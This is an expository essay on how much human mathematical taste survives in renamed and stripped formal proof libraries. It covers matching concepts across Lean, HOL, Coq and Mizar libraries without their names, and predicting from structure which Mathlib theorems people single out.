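# Human mathematical taste in the structure of formal libraries: definitions, lemmas, order and proof style

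## What renaming and stripping remove from a formal library and what they leave

A formal library is a body of definitions and theorems whose proofs a computer has checked. People write such libraries with a proof assistant, a program that accepts definitions and claims in a precise language and rejects any proof with a gap. Well-known examples are Mathlib, which a large community writes and reviews for the proof assistant Lean, and set.mm, the main library of the Metamath system. The computer checks that each theorem follows from the axioms, but people choose which theorems to include.

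The axioms permit infinitely many definitions and theorems, and people write down very few of them. Mathematical taste is the set of preferences people use to choose among equally valid definitions, statements and proofs. Names and comments show some of this taste. Sanitizing a library means replacing its meaningful names with arbitrary ones and deleting its comments and documentation. The sanitized library keeps its definitions, lemmas, order and proofs, which people also chose. How much human taste does that structure carry, and could anyone extract it?

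### A definition and a theorem in Lean

Lean's official tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, contains an example short enough to follow completely. Here it is with a comment on each item, the types of the variables spelled out and some labels changed:

```lean
/-- A number is even if it is twice some number. -/
def IsEven (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ b, a = 2 * b

/-- The sum of two even numbers is even. -/
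theorem even_plus_even {a b : Nat} (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨w1, ea⟩, ⟨w2, eb⟩ =>
    ⟨w1 + w2, by rw [ea, eb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Both items are declarations, which are the named items in a library. `IsEven` is a definition under which a natural number `a` is even when there is some `b` with `a = 2 * b`. The theorem `even_plus_even` takes a proof `ha` that `a` is even and a proof `hb` that `b` is even, and returns a proof that `a + b` is even. A lemma is a theorem that people state mainly to use in proving others, and Lean checks it in the same way as any other theorem.

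The proof begins by opening up the two assumptions. If `a` is even, there is a number `w1` with `a = 2 * w1`, and likewise a `w2` for `b`. The proof then offers `w1 + w2` as the number whose double is `a + b`. It remains to show that this is correct, and `rw` ("rewrite") does so. `rw` is a tactic, a command that builds part of a formal proof. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, treat a tactic as a function from one proof state to the next, where a proof state lists the current assumptions and goals. If $\mathcal{L}(T)$ is the state that a statement $T$ starts from and $\varnothing$ is the state with no goals left, then tactics $t_1, \dots, t_k$ prove $T$ when

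$$(t_k \circ \cdots \circ t_1)(\mathcal{L}(T)) = \varnothing.$$

In the example, the three rewrites take the goal through these forms:

```text
a + b = 2 * (w1 + w2)
2 * w1 + b = 2 * (w1 + w2)
2 * w1 + 2 * w2 = 2 * (w1 + w2)
2 * w1 + 2 * w2 = 2 * w1 + 2 * w2
```

Both sides of the last line are identical, so Lean closes the goal. The final rewrite used `Nat.mul_add`, the library's distributive law.

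The tactics produce a proof term, the complete derivation that Lean verifies after they have run. A term refers to earlier lemmas by name instead of containing their proofs, as the course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explain, and a large library would be unworkable without this sharing. The library's dependency graph has an arrow from each declaration to every earlier one that its statement or proof uses. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph from a February 2026 copy of Mathlib and counts 308,129 declarations and 8.4 million arrows. Of these arrows, 8.1% come from statements alone, 43.9% from proofs alone and 48% from both, so a good part of the graph depends on how people happened to prove things.

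### The same lines without their names

After sanitizing, the example might look like this:

```lean
def d41 (x1 : d3) : Prop := ∃ x2, x1 = d9 d5 x2

theorem d42 {x1 x2 : d3} (x3 : d41 x1) (x4 : d41 x2) :
    d41 (d8 x1 x2) :=
  match x3, x4 with
  | ⟨x5, x6⟩, ⟨x7, x8⟩ =>
    ⟨d8 x5 x7, by rw [x6, x8, d27]⟩
```

The natural numbers are now `d3`, the number two `d5`, addition `d8`, multiplication `d9` and the distributive law `d27`. The keywords and logical symbols are part of Lean, so they stay. The code is slightly simplified, because Lean expands even `2 * b` into references to several declarations for numerals and operators. Given the earlier declarations under their new names, Lean accepts this version as it did the original.

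The idea of renaming mathematical terms is older than computers. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh recalls a remark attributed to David Hilbert, whose axioms for geometry appeared in 1899, that one must be able to replace point, line and plane with "table, chair, beer glass". Venkatesh replies that the two vocabularies are equivalent mathematically but not psychologically, and that nobody would ever understand geometry written in terms of tables, chairs and beer glasses.

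How much information renaming removes depends on which names are replaced. Replacing `w1` with `x5` removes almost none, and Lean already treats expressions that differ only in the names of such local variables as equivalent. *The Tactician's Web of Large-Scale Formal Knowledge* (Blaauwbroek, 2024) turns libraries for the proof assistant Coq into one large graph, in which an arrow to the place that introduces a variable replaces the variable's name. Blaauwbroek argues that local names are mostly single letters or short abbreviations, often machine-made, and almost never carry meaning. The graph keeps the names of definitions, which carry meaning more often.

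A program can partly rebuild a theorem's name after it is removed, because Mathlib's convention makes the name close to a summary of the statement. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021) reports a test in which a model read the statements of about 2,800 theorems it had never seen and guessed their names. Its first guess matched the real name exactly 20.1% of the time, and one of its first sixteen guesses did so 30.0% of the time. The statements still contained words like "add" and "mul", and without those the model would have had far less to work from.

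Names also classify results by subject. The prefix in `Nat.mul_add`, for example, puts the law among the facts about natural numbers. Li and colleagues compared this classification with the clusters that form in the dependency graph and found an agreement of only 0.34, on a scale where 0 means unrelated groupings and 1 means identical ones. Renaming therefore removes some information that can't be recovered from the logical dependencies. The division into files might restore it, since file layout and name prefixes agreed at 0.71, so scrambling the names but keeping the files preserves much of the human classification.

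Renaming and stripping don't change which concepts are defined, which facts are stated, or how they are proved. Somebody chose to define the concept now called `d41`, but not the numbers that leave remainder 3 or 8 on division by 11, though Lean would accept that definition just as readily. Somebody also stated that sums of even numbers are even, but not the equally true fact that `a + 3 * b + 4` is even whenever `a` and `b` are. The tutorial also gives a longer proof of the same theorem, and a reader could tell the two proofs apart with every name removed, because the longer one opens the assumptions one at a time and passes through `2 * w1 + 2 * w2` in an explicit chain of equalities.

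Most people who use formal libraries have no reason to rename or strip them. Blaauwbroek drops local names for a practical reason, because a proving program that doesn't have to invent names has fewer possible moves to choose from. The motive for sanitizing a whole library is that some researchers want a strong prover that has learned nothing about people. They want this because people could check such a system's work more independently and it would be less able to manipulate them, as *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, argues. A library of human mathematics is valuable training data for such a prover, but it carries traces of the people who wrote it, and names and comments are the easiest of these to delete. The essay cautions that even a task as abstract as puzzle solving contains information about whoever designed the puzzles.

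### The layers that survive, and what would remove them

| Surviving layer | In the example | Operation that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of definitions | `d41` exists | Unfolding: replace each use of a definition with what it abbreviates |
| Choice of statements | Closure under addition is a theorem | Substituting theorems that a program has sampled |
| Order | `d27` comes before `d42` | Shuffling, as far as the dependencies allow |
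| Division into lemmas | `d27` stands apart from `d42` | Inlining: replace each use of a lemma with a copy of its proof |
| Proof steps | Open both assumptions, add the witnesses, rewrite three times | Discarding the proofs and having a program find new ones |

None of these operations is as clean as renaming. Unfolding `d41` turns the theorem into the statement that if some number doubled gives `a`, and some number doubled gives `b`, then some number doubled gives `a + b`. The name is gone, but the pattern "some number doubled gives" occurs three times, and a program that looked for repetition could restore the definition. Inlining has a similar weakness, since copies of one proof resemble each other. Its more serious drawback is that it lengthens proofs. Cut elimination, logicians' systematic way of removing every intermediate claim, can make them enormously longer.

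Shuffling can change only the part of the order that logic doesn't fix, but that part is large. Li and colleagues found that Mathlib's declarations form 84 layers of dependency, averaging about 3,700 declarations each, and no declaration depends on another in its own layer. The files into which people sorted the declarations form 153 layers. There are more layers of files because importing a file brings in everything it contains and imports, whether or not the new material needs it.

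A proof's steps appear in both its tactic commands and its proof term, so deleting the commands leaves some of the steps visible. In the lecture notes' example, a proof that addition is commutative, the term still contains `Nat.recAux` and `Eq.mpr`, which induction and rewriting produce. Removing the human route entirely requires discarding the proof and having a machine search for another, whose steps will then reflect how the machine searches.

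The choice of which theorems to state is the hardest layer of human taste to remove, because it remains as long as the theorems do. Their wording can be varied, and it strongly affects how current provers perform. Olejniczak and colleagues rewrote formal problems into equivalent ones by reordering arguments, doing small algebraic manipulations or changing notation, and gave them to provers based on large language models. Some theorems that a prover had solved nearly every time became almost unsolvable for it after the rewrite. The form in which a person states a theorem can therefore determine whether a prover solves it, and renaming leaves that form intact.

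### Where surviving structure could come from

It would be a mistake to attribute every feature that survives renaming and stripping to taste, because such features could have at least four sources: human interest, human limits of memory and attention, the proof assistant's tooling, and mathematics itself.

Human interest is the easiest to believe in and perhaps the hardest to isolate. Venkatesh quotes the American mathematician Edward Huntington on a definition from Boolean algebra, which introduces a symbol ∨ by setting a ∨ b = (a′b′)′. Why did anyone give this combination of symbols a name? Huntington's answer was that mathematics as such cannot tell us. The postulates fix what a(b ∨ c) equals once somebody asks, but nothing in them requires anybody to ask. Mathlib has a small case of a theorem that people stated without needing it for anything. In Testa (2022), in *even/odd*, a discussion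 among the library's contributors, Testa describes proving the lemmas on sums of even and odd numbers once, in a general setting, and deleting the separate copies for natural numbers and integers. Nothing else in Mathlib had been using those copies. A program that pruned unused results would have removed them long before. They were there, presumably, because facts about even and odd numbers are what one expects a library to have. (The deletion did break code that another contributor was writing outside Mathlib, so "unused" has its limits.)

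The limits of what people can hold in mind also shape a library. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) uses our limited time, energy, memory and processing capacity to explain why we value definitions that are easy to use and proofs that are easy to follow. Breaking a proof into lemmas reduces how much we have to think about at once. Avigad compares this to assembling a machine with a few parts on the table, more on nearby shelves and the rest in a warehouse. In the proof about even numbers, the table holds four numbers and two equations, and the distributive law comes from the warehouse. Li and colleagues find in Mathlib's graph that the number of results a single proof uses stays bounded, while the number of proofs that use a given result has no evident ceiling. They attribute the bound to human cognition, but it may not be specific to humans. Automated provers also keep a small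 active set of facts and a larger passive store, as Avigad notes, and any reasoner with finite memory might divide its proofs in a similar way.

Such a way need not be the human one. Venkatesh compares two solutions of a competition problem, which asks for all positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is constant for all large n. Venkatesh worked modulo one prime at a time, which saves memory and lets a person reuse school algebra. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, worked directly modulo ab + 1, which is usually not prime, and so did in one step what Venkatesh had done separately for each prime. One problem is weak evidence, and both solutions used modular arithmetic. Still, if mathematicians keep a concept because it suits human memory, a different concept may suit a prover whose memory works differently.

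The proof assistant also shapes the library. Li and colleagues found that 74.2% of the arrows in Mathlib's graph are invisible in the source code, because Lean inserts them automatically while it works out what an expression means. The second most cited declaration in the library, with 69,580 citations, is `Eq.refl`, the fact that everything equals itself, and its rank is not a result of anyone's taste. Tooling affects definitions as well. In March 2022 Mathlib defined an even element as one of the form 2 * k, much as the tutorial does. Testa proposed r + r instead, so that "even" would mirror "square", which is r * r, and so that a Lean tool called `to_additive`, which translates statements about multiplication into statements about addition, could produce one from the other. Kevin Buzzard, another contributor, objected that this was "abstraction for abstraction's sake", but the proposal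 was adopted. The current source code, as shown on LeanSearch, generates `Even` from `IsSquare`, and a note in it records that several proofs now need an extra step to convert between r + r and 2 * r. Renaming everything would not remove those extra steps, which result from an argument that was partly about software and partly about taste.

Mathematics itself accounts for some of what is left. Once "even" has its meaning, sums of even numbers are even for anybody, and a proof by way of the two halves will need the distributive law or something equivalent. Facts of that kind constrain a library without fixing it. A group, one of the basic structures of algebra, has a textbook definition with a few short axioms, but Venkatesh gives a single equation, whose sufficiency William McCune proved with the theorem-proving program OTTER, that defines exactly the same structures:

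$$x \cdot \big(y \cdot (((z \cdot z^{-1}) \cdot (u \cdot y)^{-1}) \cdot x)\big)^{-1} = u.$$

A library could start from that equation and lose no theorem about groups. Venkatesh could never use it in a course.

Any one feature may have several of these sources, and studying a single library more closely will not separate them. Li and colleagues leave open whether the shape of Mathlib's graph belongs to mathematics or to how people currently produce it, and they suggest running the same analysis on the libraries of other proof assistants. A feature that changed from one assistant to another would point to tooling or to the habits of a particular community. But people wrote all of those libraries, so a feature they share could equally reflect mathematics, shared interests or the limits of human memory. Separating these explanations requires mathematics selected by something other than a person,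 or a human library with one of the layers removed.

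## Recognising mathematical concepts after their names are removed

A reader of a sanitized library sees `d8` where the original had addition. Existing libraries provide a way to test whether the reader, or a program, can work out what `d8` means, because separate groups have formalized much of the same mathematics in different proof assistants, with different names and often different definitions. Müller, Gauthier and colleagues call a pair of identifiers from two collections an alignment if they stand for the same concept. A program that finds alignments without using the names has to solve the same problem as the reader, but with a second library for reference.

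### Matching constants by the theorems about them

Gauthier and Kaliszyk (2014), in *Matching concepts across HOL libraries*, tried to recognise concepts without using their names in three proof assistants with closely related logics: HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL. Definitions were a poor guide because they can differ between libraries. Isabelle/HOL, for instance, builds the integers from pairs of natural numbers, while HOL Light defines them from a subset of the real numbers. The same theorems hold for both versions, so Gauthier and Kaliszyk's program compares theorems instead.

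It begins by putting each theorem into a standard form, which removes differences such as the order of two conditions. The logical symbols keep their meaning, and a placeholder replaces every other constant. The commutative law for multiplication, $\forall x\,y.\; x \cdot y = y \cdot x$, turns into the pattern

$$\lambda a.\ \forall x\,y.\; a(x, y) = a(y, x),$$

where $\lambda a$ marks $a$ as a blank that any operation might fill. Addition fits the blank too, and so does the greatest common divisor, so sharing this pattern is weak evidence of a match. The program therefore gives rare patterns more weight. Suppose that constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, from different libraries, have $n_1$ and $n_2$ patterns, and that $k_1(p)$ constants in the first library and $k_2(p)$ in the second have the pattern $p$. Then

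$$\text{score}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{1}{\log(2 + n_1 n_2)} \sum_{p} \frac{1}{k_1(p)\, k_2(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the patterns that the two constants share. In HOL Light 25 constants had the commutativity pattern, and in HOL4 40 did, so sharing it adds only a thousandth to the sum. A pattern that a single constant has in each library adds 1. The logarithm corrects for constants with so many theorems that they share some patterns by accident.

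The program accepts the highest-scoring pair of constants whose types agree and treats the two as one known constant. It then rewrites all the theorems and scores everything again. Each match makes other patterns more specific. For example, once the program has paired the two zeros, the law $a(x, 0) = x$ fits fewer operations than $a(x, b) = x$ did with an unknown $b$.

The 112 highest-ranked pairs of constants between HOL4 and HOL Light were all correct. The first error had come at rank 39 when the program made a single pass and simply counted shared patterns. Gauthier and Kaliszyk checked 432 constant pairs by hand across the three comparisons and judged 364 (84%) correct. They also found 34 correct pairs of types, for a total of 398 correct pairs. They stopped checking each list once an earlier error began to produce new ones, so the pairs further down were probably worse. They could not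 say how many true pairs the program had missed, because finding those would take someone who knew both libraries thoroughly.

Some matches failed because people had defined the same concept differently in two libraries. *Sharing HOL4 and HOL Light proof knowledge* (2015) reports that the program could not match HOL Light's complex numbers, which have their own type, with HOL4's, which are pairs of real numbers. Gauthier and Kaliszyk (2017), in *Aligning Concepts across Proof Assistant Libraries*, dealt with this by treating frequent combinations of symbols as concepts. They also extended the method to Coq, to the related system Matita, and to Mizar, whose large library is based on set theory.

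The later program scores all candidate pairs together. The theorems $x + 0 = x$ for natural numbers and $x = x \times 1$ for real numbers have the same standard form, so the program considers pairing + with ×, 0 with 1 and the naturals with the reals. Each pair's score depends on the scores of the pairs that occur with it, and the program recalculates them all until they settle, typically after about 30 rounds. Wrong pairs like these tend to end up with low scores because few other theorems support them.

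For HOL4 and HOL Light, the new version returned 303 matches, and the first suspected error came at rank 227. Matches involving Mizar were much less accurate. In its comparison with Isabelle/HOL, the second match was already suspect, and in general almost no matches after the 50th were correct. Mizar uses one + for integers, reals and complex numbers, whereas Coq has several, and an early wrong match leads to further wrong matches. Concepts seem easier to recognise without their names when two communities organise mathematics in similar ways.

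One of the program's suspected errors, pairing `rev_append` in Coq with `REV` in HOL4, was a correct match. The theorems about the two functions were a better guide to the shared concept than their names, but Gauthier and Kaliszyk recognised the match only when they compared the definitions and saw that both functions reverse one list and attach it to another.

### Singling out addition

Suppose the renamed library contains these three theorems, with their proofs omitted:

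```lean
theorem d12 (x1 x2 : d3) : d8 x1 x2 = d8 x2 x1
theorem d13 (x1 x2 x3 : d3) :
    d8 (d8 x1 x2) x3 = d8 x1 (d8 x2 x3)
theorem d14 (x1 : d3) : d8 x1 d4 = x1
```

These lemmas state that `d8` is commutative and associative and that `d4` is an identity for it. Many operations fit this description, including addition and multiplication of natural numbers, the larger of two natural numbers, the union of two sets, and addition of integers. Three more lemmas, written here with $\circ$ for `d8` and $e$ for `d4`, rule out everything except addition on the natural numbers.

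| Further lemma | Examples it rules out |
|---|---|
| If $x \circ z = y \circ z$, then $x = y$ | Multiplication of natural numbers (take $z = 0$), maximum, union |
| If $x \circ y = e$, then $x = e$ | Addition of integers, addition on a clock face |
| There is some $u \neq e$ such that any property that holds for $e$, and passes from each $x$ to $x \circ u$, holds for everything | Addition of non-negative real numbers, multiplication of positive whole numbers |

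By the last lemma, every element is $e$ combined with some number of copies of $u$. Different numbers of copies give different elements. If $m$ copies and a larger number $n$ gave the same element, cancelling $m$ copies from each side would leave $n - m$ copies of $u$ equal to $e$, and the second lemma would then make $u$ equal to $e$, which it isn't. So the elements correspond exactly to 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and $\circ$ adds the numbers of copies.

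Concepts in a real library can usually be recognised without such a neat characterisation. Integers and matrices both form rings, structures with addition and multiplication, so they share many laws. But all three libraries in the 2014 study contained the theorem that every integer is a natural number or the negative of one. Gauthier and Kaliszyk's program could recognise the integers from this theorem and other patterns specific to them.

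### Provers that ignore names

Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban (2019), in *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning*, built a neural network that receives formulas as a graph. Each function or relation has an unlabelled node, so renaming all the symbols can't change the network's output. The network repeatedly updates the numbers at every node from those at neighbouring nodes, until they describe each symbol's role.

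They then trained the network to predict the missing Mizar names and tested it on 3,252 unseen problems. It named 70% of the symbols in the conjectures correctly, and it got every symbol right in 16.7% of the conjectures. The wrong symbols were often analogous to the right ones, such as 0 in place of 1 or minus in place of plus. For one theorem about complex vector spaces, it consistently predicted the names for real vector spaces. The resulting statement was also a theorem in Mizar's library, and it was not in the training data.

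Some of these confusions are unavoidable. One test problem was the set identity

$$(X \cap Y) \cup (Y \cap Z) \cup (Z \cap X) = (X \cup Y) \cap (Y \cup Z) \cap (Z \cup X).$$

Exchanging ∩ and ∪ gives the same equation with its sides swapped. The network assigned a probability of about 0.75 to the correct reading and 0.2 to the exchanged one. Nothing in the equation favours either reading, apart from someone's choice of which half to write on which side. The network's input also included the facts listed alongside the problem, which may explain the preference.

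Such networks guided provers well despite ignoring names. When this network chose its steps, the small prover leanCoP solved 13,300 problems after one round of learning, against 8,920 for an earlier system, rlCoP. By the third round the lead had narrowed, with 14,002 problems solved against 10,959. The two systems used different learning methods, so the gain can't be credited to the missing names alone.

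In *ENIGMA Anonymous*, Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2020) tried a cruder method with the prover E. In one version, every function of two arguments becomes `f2`, so plus and times look identical. With ten seconds per problem, E solved 14,966 of 57,880 Mizar problems without learning, 24,347 with this crude guide, and 23,262 with a graph network of Olšák's kind. Jakubův and colleagues call this comparable to the best methods that use names. According to the survey *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (2024), the crude version was mainly a baseline and did surprisingly well. The name-guessing test is better evidence about recognition, though, because the crude version makes plus and times indistinguishable.

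*Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024) addresses concepts that are new to a prover. Its network computes a numerical description of a new Coq definition from the definition's structure and the descriptions of the concepts it uses. One trained version also uses the definition's name, and another does not. Adding the task of describing definitions raised the share of theorems proved from 17.4% to 26.1%. This increase measures the benefit of using the contents of definitions, not the effect of removing their names.

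### Renaming and language models

Provers based on large language models read theorems as text, so renaming can affect them. Blaauwbroek and colleagues describe models that recall lemmas from their training data and write down the lemmas' names. In a renamed library, none of those names would exist.

The rewriting experiments of Olejniczak and colleagues include a milder kind of renaming, which changes the names of variables and hypotheses but keeps those of Lean and Mathlib. They had GPT-5.4 write 5 to 15 equivalent versions of each of 488 competition problems, then rename the variables and hypotheses in a fifth of these versions. With eight attempts at each problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 78.4% of the validation problems in their original form and 71.1% when given a randomly chosen rewrite of each. On the test problems, the figures were 61.7% and 59.7%. Olejniczak and colleagues take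 the larger drop on the validation problems as a sign that the model depends on surface forms that influenced its selection. When the same model reasoned at length before writing its proof, its validation score fell less, from 78.1% to 75.9%.

These figures combine renaming with reordering and algebraic changes, so we can't tell from them how much renaming alone reduces performance. Graph networks are designed to be unaffected by renaming, but Olejniczak and colleagues observe that these networks have not scaled well to harder problems, so the provers least sensitive to names are not the strongest.

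### Conventions that survive renaming

The text of formal libraries differs partly because they use different names, and partly because they make different choices about cases that ordinary mathematics leaves open or handles informally. Renaming doesn't change those choices.

| Library | 1 / 0 for real numbers | 2 − 5 for natural numbers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 0 | 0 | Filters |
| Isabelle/HOL | 0 | 0 | Filters |
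| HOL Light | 0 | 0 | Nets |
| Mizar | 0 | −3 | Separate definitions for sequences and functions |
| set.mm | Outside the operation's domain | −3 | Separate definitions for sequences and functions |

Each choice leaves marks on the theorems. Since Mathlib sets $x / 0$ to 0, its law $(a + b)/c = a/c + b/c$ needs no condition on $c$, while the version in set.mm requires $c \neq 0$. Mathlib's subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so $a - b + b = a$ needs the condition $b \le a$. In Mizar and set.mm the natural numbers are themselves complex numbers, and ordinary subtraction gives −3. (Mizar has a second operation that stops at 0.)

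A filter is a collection of sets that contains every superset of each member and the intersection of any two members. With filters, or the related notion of nets, one definition covers limits of sequences, limits at a point, one-sided limits and limits at infinity. Even with the names removed, a reader would notice that a library using either one has a single theorem about composing limits where another library has several.

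A reader could identify which community wrote a library from the combination of such choices, though not from any single one. Mathlib and Isabelle/HOL match on all three, partly because Johannes Hölzl worked on filters in Isabelle/HOL and then in Mathlib. They differ in other habits. Gauthier and Kaliszyk found that general laws such as commutativity recur less often in Isabelle/HOL, because its type classes let people state a law once for many structures. Coq's standard library has six definitions of the natural numbers, some convenient for proof and others for computation. In Mizar's foundations, 0 is also the empty set.

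These choices partly reflect taste. In Lean and the HOL systems every function must return something, so people have to give $1/0$ a value, but they can choose which one. Similarly, the integer 2 has no inverse among the integers, and Mathlib's general inverse for rings returns 0 in that case, while the Mathematical Components library for Coq returns 2. People chose these values because they wanted fewer conditions in their theorems.

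### Identifying a concept and learning about people

Recognising `d8` as addition shows that the renamed library contains arithmetic, but not who or what wrote it. Addition on the natural numbers obeys the same laws for any author, so a library written by something that had never met a human being could contain all six of the lemmas used above.

Recognising a renamed concept also requires something to match it against. Gauthier and Kaliszyk's programs had a second library, and Olšák's network had thousands of correct names to learn from. A prover trained only on a renamed library may use addition well and still have nothing that connects `d8` with the word "plus" or with anything people do. If it later reads ordinary mathematical text, it can make that connection and combine what it has learned about `d8` with what it learns about people from the text.

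Gauthier and Kaliszyk note that their matching method works as long as developers state the properties of their objects in fairly similar ways. Mizar and Coq had 833 properties in common despite their very different foundations. This overlap is evidence about people, because two libraries of true but arbitrarily chosen theorems would have given the program much less to compare. A program that learned from one library which theorems people single out would rely on the same kind of agreement to judge another library. But some of the agreement would arise without people, because commutativity is short and any search that began with short statements would soon reach it.

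Other matches are harder to explain that way. One of the correct pairs between Isabelle/HOL and Mizar is the inverse cosine. The cosine takes each value infinitely often, so it has an inverse only once someone has chosen an interval for the angles. Both libraries use the interval from 0 to π. The interval from π to 2π would work equally well logically, and the two groups agree because both inherited the convention from the same trigonometry.

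## Predicting from structure which theorems mathematicians single out

People choose which theorems to put in a formal library, then treat some of them as more important than others. They announce a few at the top of a file, list the famous ones and name some. Sanitizing deletes most of these records along with the other comments. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tests how well a program can reconstruct the records from the theorems, their proofs and the earlier results they use. This is the most direct test so far of whether a library's structure shows which theorems people find interesting.

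### Three labels in Mathlib

Gangloff took 237,115 theorems from Mathlib, leaving out most of those that Lean generates automatically, and recorded three ways people had singled some of them out. A theorem counts as marked if the documentation at the top of its file includes it among the main results, which is true of 3,205 theorems. It counts as listed if any of four lists kept alongside Mathlib links to it. These include Wiedijk's list of 100 famous theorems and a list covering an undergraduate curriculum. It counts as named if its own comment gives it a name such as "Fermat's little theorem". The 1,684 named theorems include some false hits, such as "Key technical lemma", but the results held when Gangloff kept only the 1,098 named after a person.

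The three labels overlap very little. Of the theorems that are listed or named, only 10% are both, and the other pairs of labels overlap even less. So if the same features predict all three labels, it can't be because the labels pick out the same theorems.

The labels measure interest only indirectly. Gangloff assumes only that a group is more likely to single out theorems it finds more interesting. But a theorem by a famous mathematician gets a name more easily, and a curriculum may include a result because it is easy to teach.

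### Fifteen features and a weighted sum

Gangloff's main model uses fifteen features that a program can compute as soon as someone has proved the theorem. They include the statement's length, its number of hypotheses, and its surprise, which measures how badly a language model predicts its text. Another feature is novelty, the distance between a language model's representations of the theorem and of the most similar earlier declaration.

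Among the features of the proof, dependency height is the length of the longest chain of uses below the theorem. The theorem on sums of even numbers uses the distributive law, which uses earlier facts about multiplication, and so on down. Another feature divides the length of the proof by the length of the statement. A third measures how widely the proof draws on different subfields, meaning Mathlib's top-level folders, such as Algebra and Topology. If a fraction $p_k$ of the declarations a theorem uses lies in subfield $k$, the feature is

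$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

It is 0 when all the uses come from one subfield, 1 when they divide evenly between two, and 2 when they divide evenly among four.

A separate group of features describes later usage, such as how many proofs use the theorem and how much text the library saves by stating it once. *Lemma Mining over HOL Light* (2013) had already scored lemmas by their size, dependencies and uses. Gangloff's study instead fits the weight of each feature to people's selections.

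The model replaces each measurement with its percentile within the theorem's subfield, because a long proof in one subfield may be ordinary in another. It then takes a weighted sum of the percentiles $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_{15}$ and converts it into a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{singled out}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1\varphi_1 + \cdots + w_{15}\varphi_{15})}}.$$

The number $b$ adjusts for how rare the label is. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best separate the theorems people singled out from the rest. Gangloff divided the theorems into five parts, fitted the weights on four and tested them on the fifth, in each of the five possible ways. All the theorems from one file went into the same part. People write neighbouring theorems together and they resemble each other, so the model could otherwise have done well on a theorem merely because its neighbours were used to fit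 the weights.

The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random marked theorem above a random unmarked one. Suppose a subfield has two marked theorems, with scores 9 and 4, and three unmarked ones, with scores 6, 3 and 1. The score correctly orders five of the six pairs of a marked and an unmarked theorem, all except 4 against 6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A random score would get 0.5 on average.

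### How well the features predict each label

| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Statement features only | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.793 |
| Proof features only | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Dependency height only | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Later usage only | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
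| Language model's rating of the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |

Given a marked and an unmarked theorem from the same subfield, the model ranks the marked one higher 78% of the time. That is far better than chance but not accurate enough to list the main results, because in a subfield with 10,000 unmarked theorems, about 2,200 would rank above an average marked one.

Dependency height alone provides most of the predictive power. Being at the top of a long chain of dependencies is a fairly good sign that somebody cares about a theorem. Beyond height, the features that help depend on the label. Main results are distinguished mostly by their proofs, while listed or named theorems can already be recognised from their statements.

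Adding later usage to the fifteen features changed the three scores by 0.000, +0.003 and −0.001. This may be because the most used declarations in Mathlib tend to be basic facts rather than important theorems. Li and colleagues found, for example, that the Chinese remainder theorem isn't among the 100 most cited.

The undated project *A Graph of Formal Mathematics* appears to contradict this. It reports that named theorems are cited more than unnamed ones, an effect equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.75. However, its graph of Mathlib has only 387,000 arrows, while Li and colleagues counted 8.4 million, and it apparently compares theorems across subfields, so Gangloff's lower figure for usage is safer.

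The features might partly reflect fame that a theorem acquired later, because contributors might rewrite the proof of a result once it is celebrated. Gangloff checked this in Mathlib's history by fitting the model to the lists as they stood at four past dates and predicting which theorems people would add afterwards. The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.85, and slightly higher on theorems whose text nobody had changed in the meantime. Many of the additions, such as Roth's theorem, were famous long before anyone formalized them, so the test shows how well the model predicts curators' choices more than how well it predicts the direction of mathematics.

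The last row of the table comes from Qwen2.5-32B, a language model that Gangloff prompted to rate each theorem from 0 (a routine lemma) to 9 (a landmark). When the model was also given the proof, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems and better on listed ones. Gangloff attributes the better result on listed theorems to what the model had learned about which results people teach and survey. Combining the features with the model's rating of the statement gave 0.813, 0.871 and 0.844, so each contains information that the other lacks.

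### What full renaming would remove

For these scores, Gangloff hid the theorems' own names from the language models but left the names used inside the statements, so the models could still read words like "prime" and "continuous".

| Feature | AUROC alone (marked, listed, named) | After full renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency height | 0.725, 0.715, 0.708 | Unchanged |
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685, 0.666, 0.693 | Unchanged |
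| Number of hypotheses | 0.561, 0.649, 0.681 | Unchanged |
| Statement length | 0.502, 0.603, 0.652 | Unchanged |
| Spread over subfields | 0.636, 0.651, 0.657 | Unchanged if the folders stay |
| Novelty against earlier results | 0.554, 0.506, 0.505 | Mostly lost |
| Surprise to a general language model | 0.491, 0.298, 0.295 | Mostly lost |

Lengths, heights and counts don't depend on names, as long as the program counts symbols rather than letters. But surprise does depend on names, because a model trained on human writing can't identify a familiar topic from `d41 (d8 x1 x2)`.

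An AUROC below 0.5 means that the theorems people single out tend to have lower values. Ranking the least surprising theorems first would therefore give 0.702 for listed theorems and 0.705 for named ones, almost as good as dependency height. Surprise alone does not help predict marked theorems. Renaming would probably lower the score for marked theorems only a little, to somewhere between the 0.725 of dependency height and the 0.783 of the full model. It could lower the scores for listed and named theorems more, since part of the prediction there comes from human text and not from the library.

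### Shared weights and individual taste

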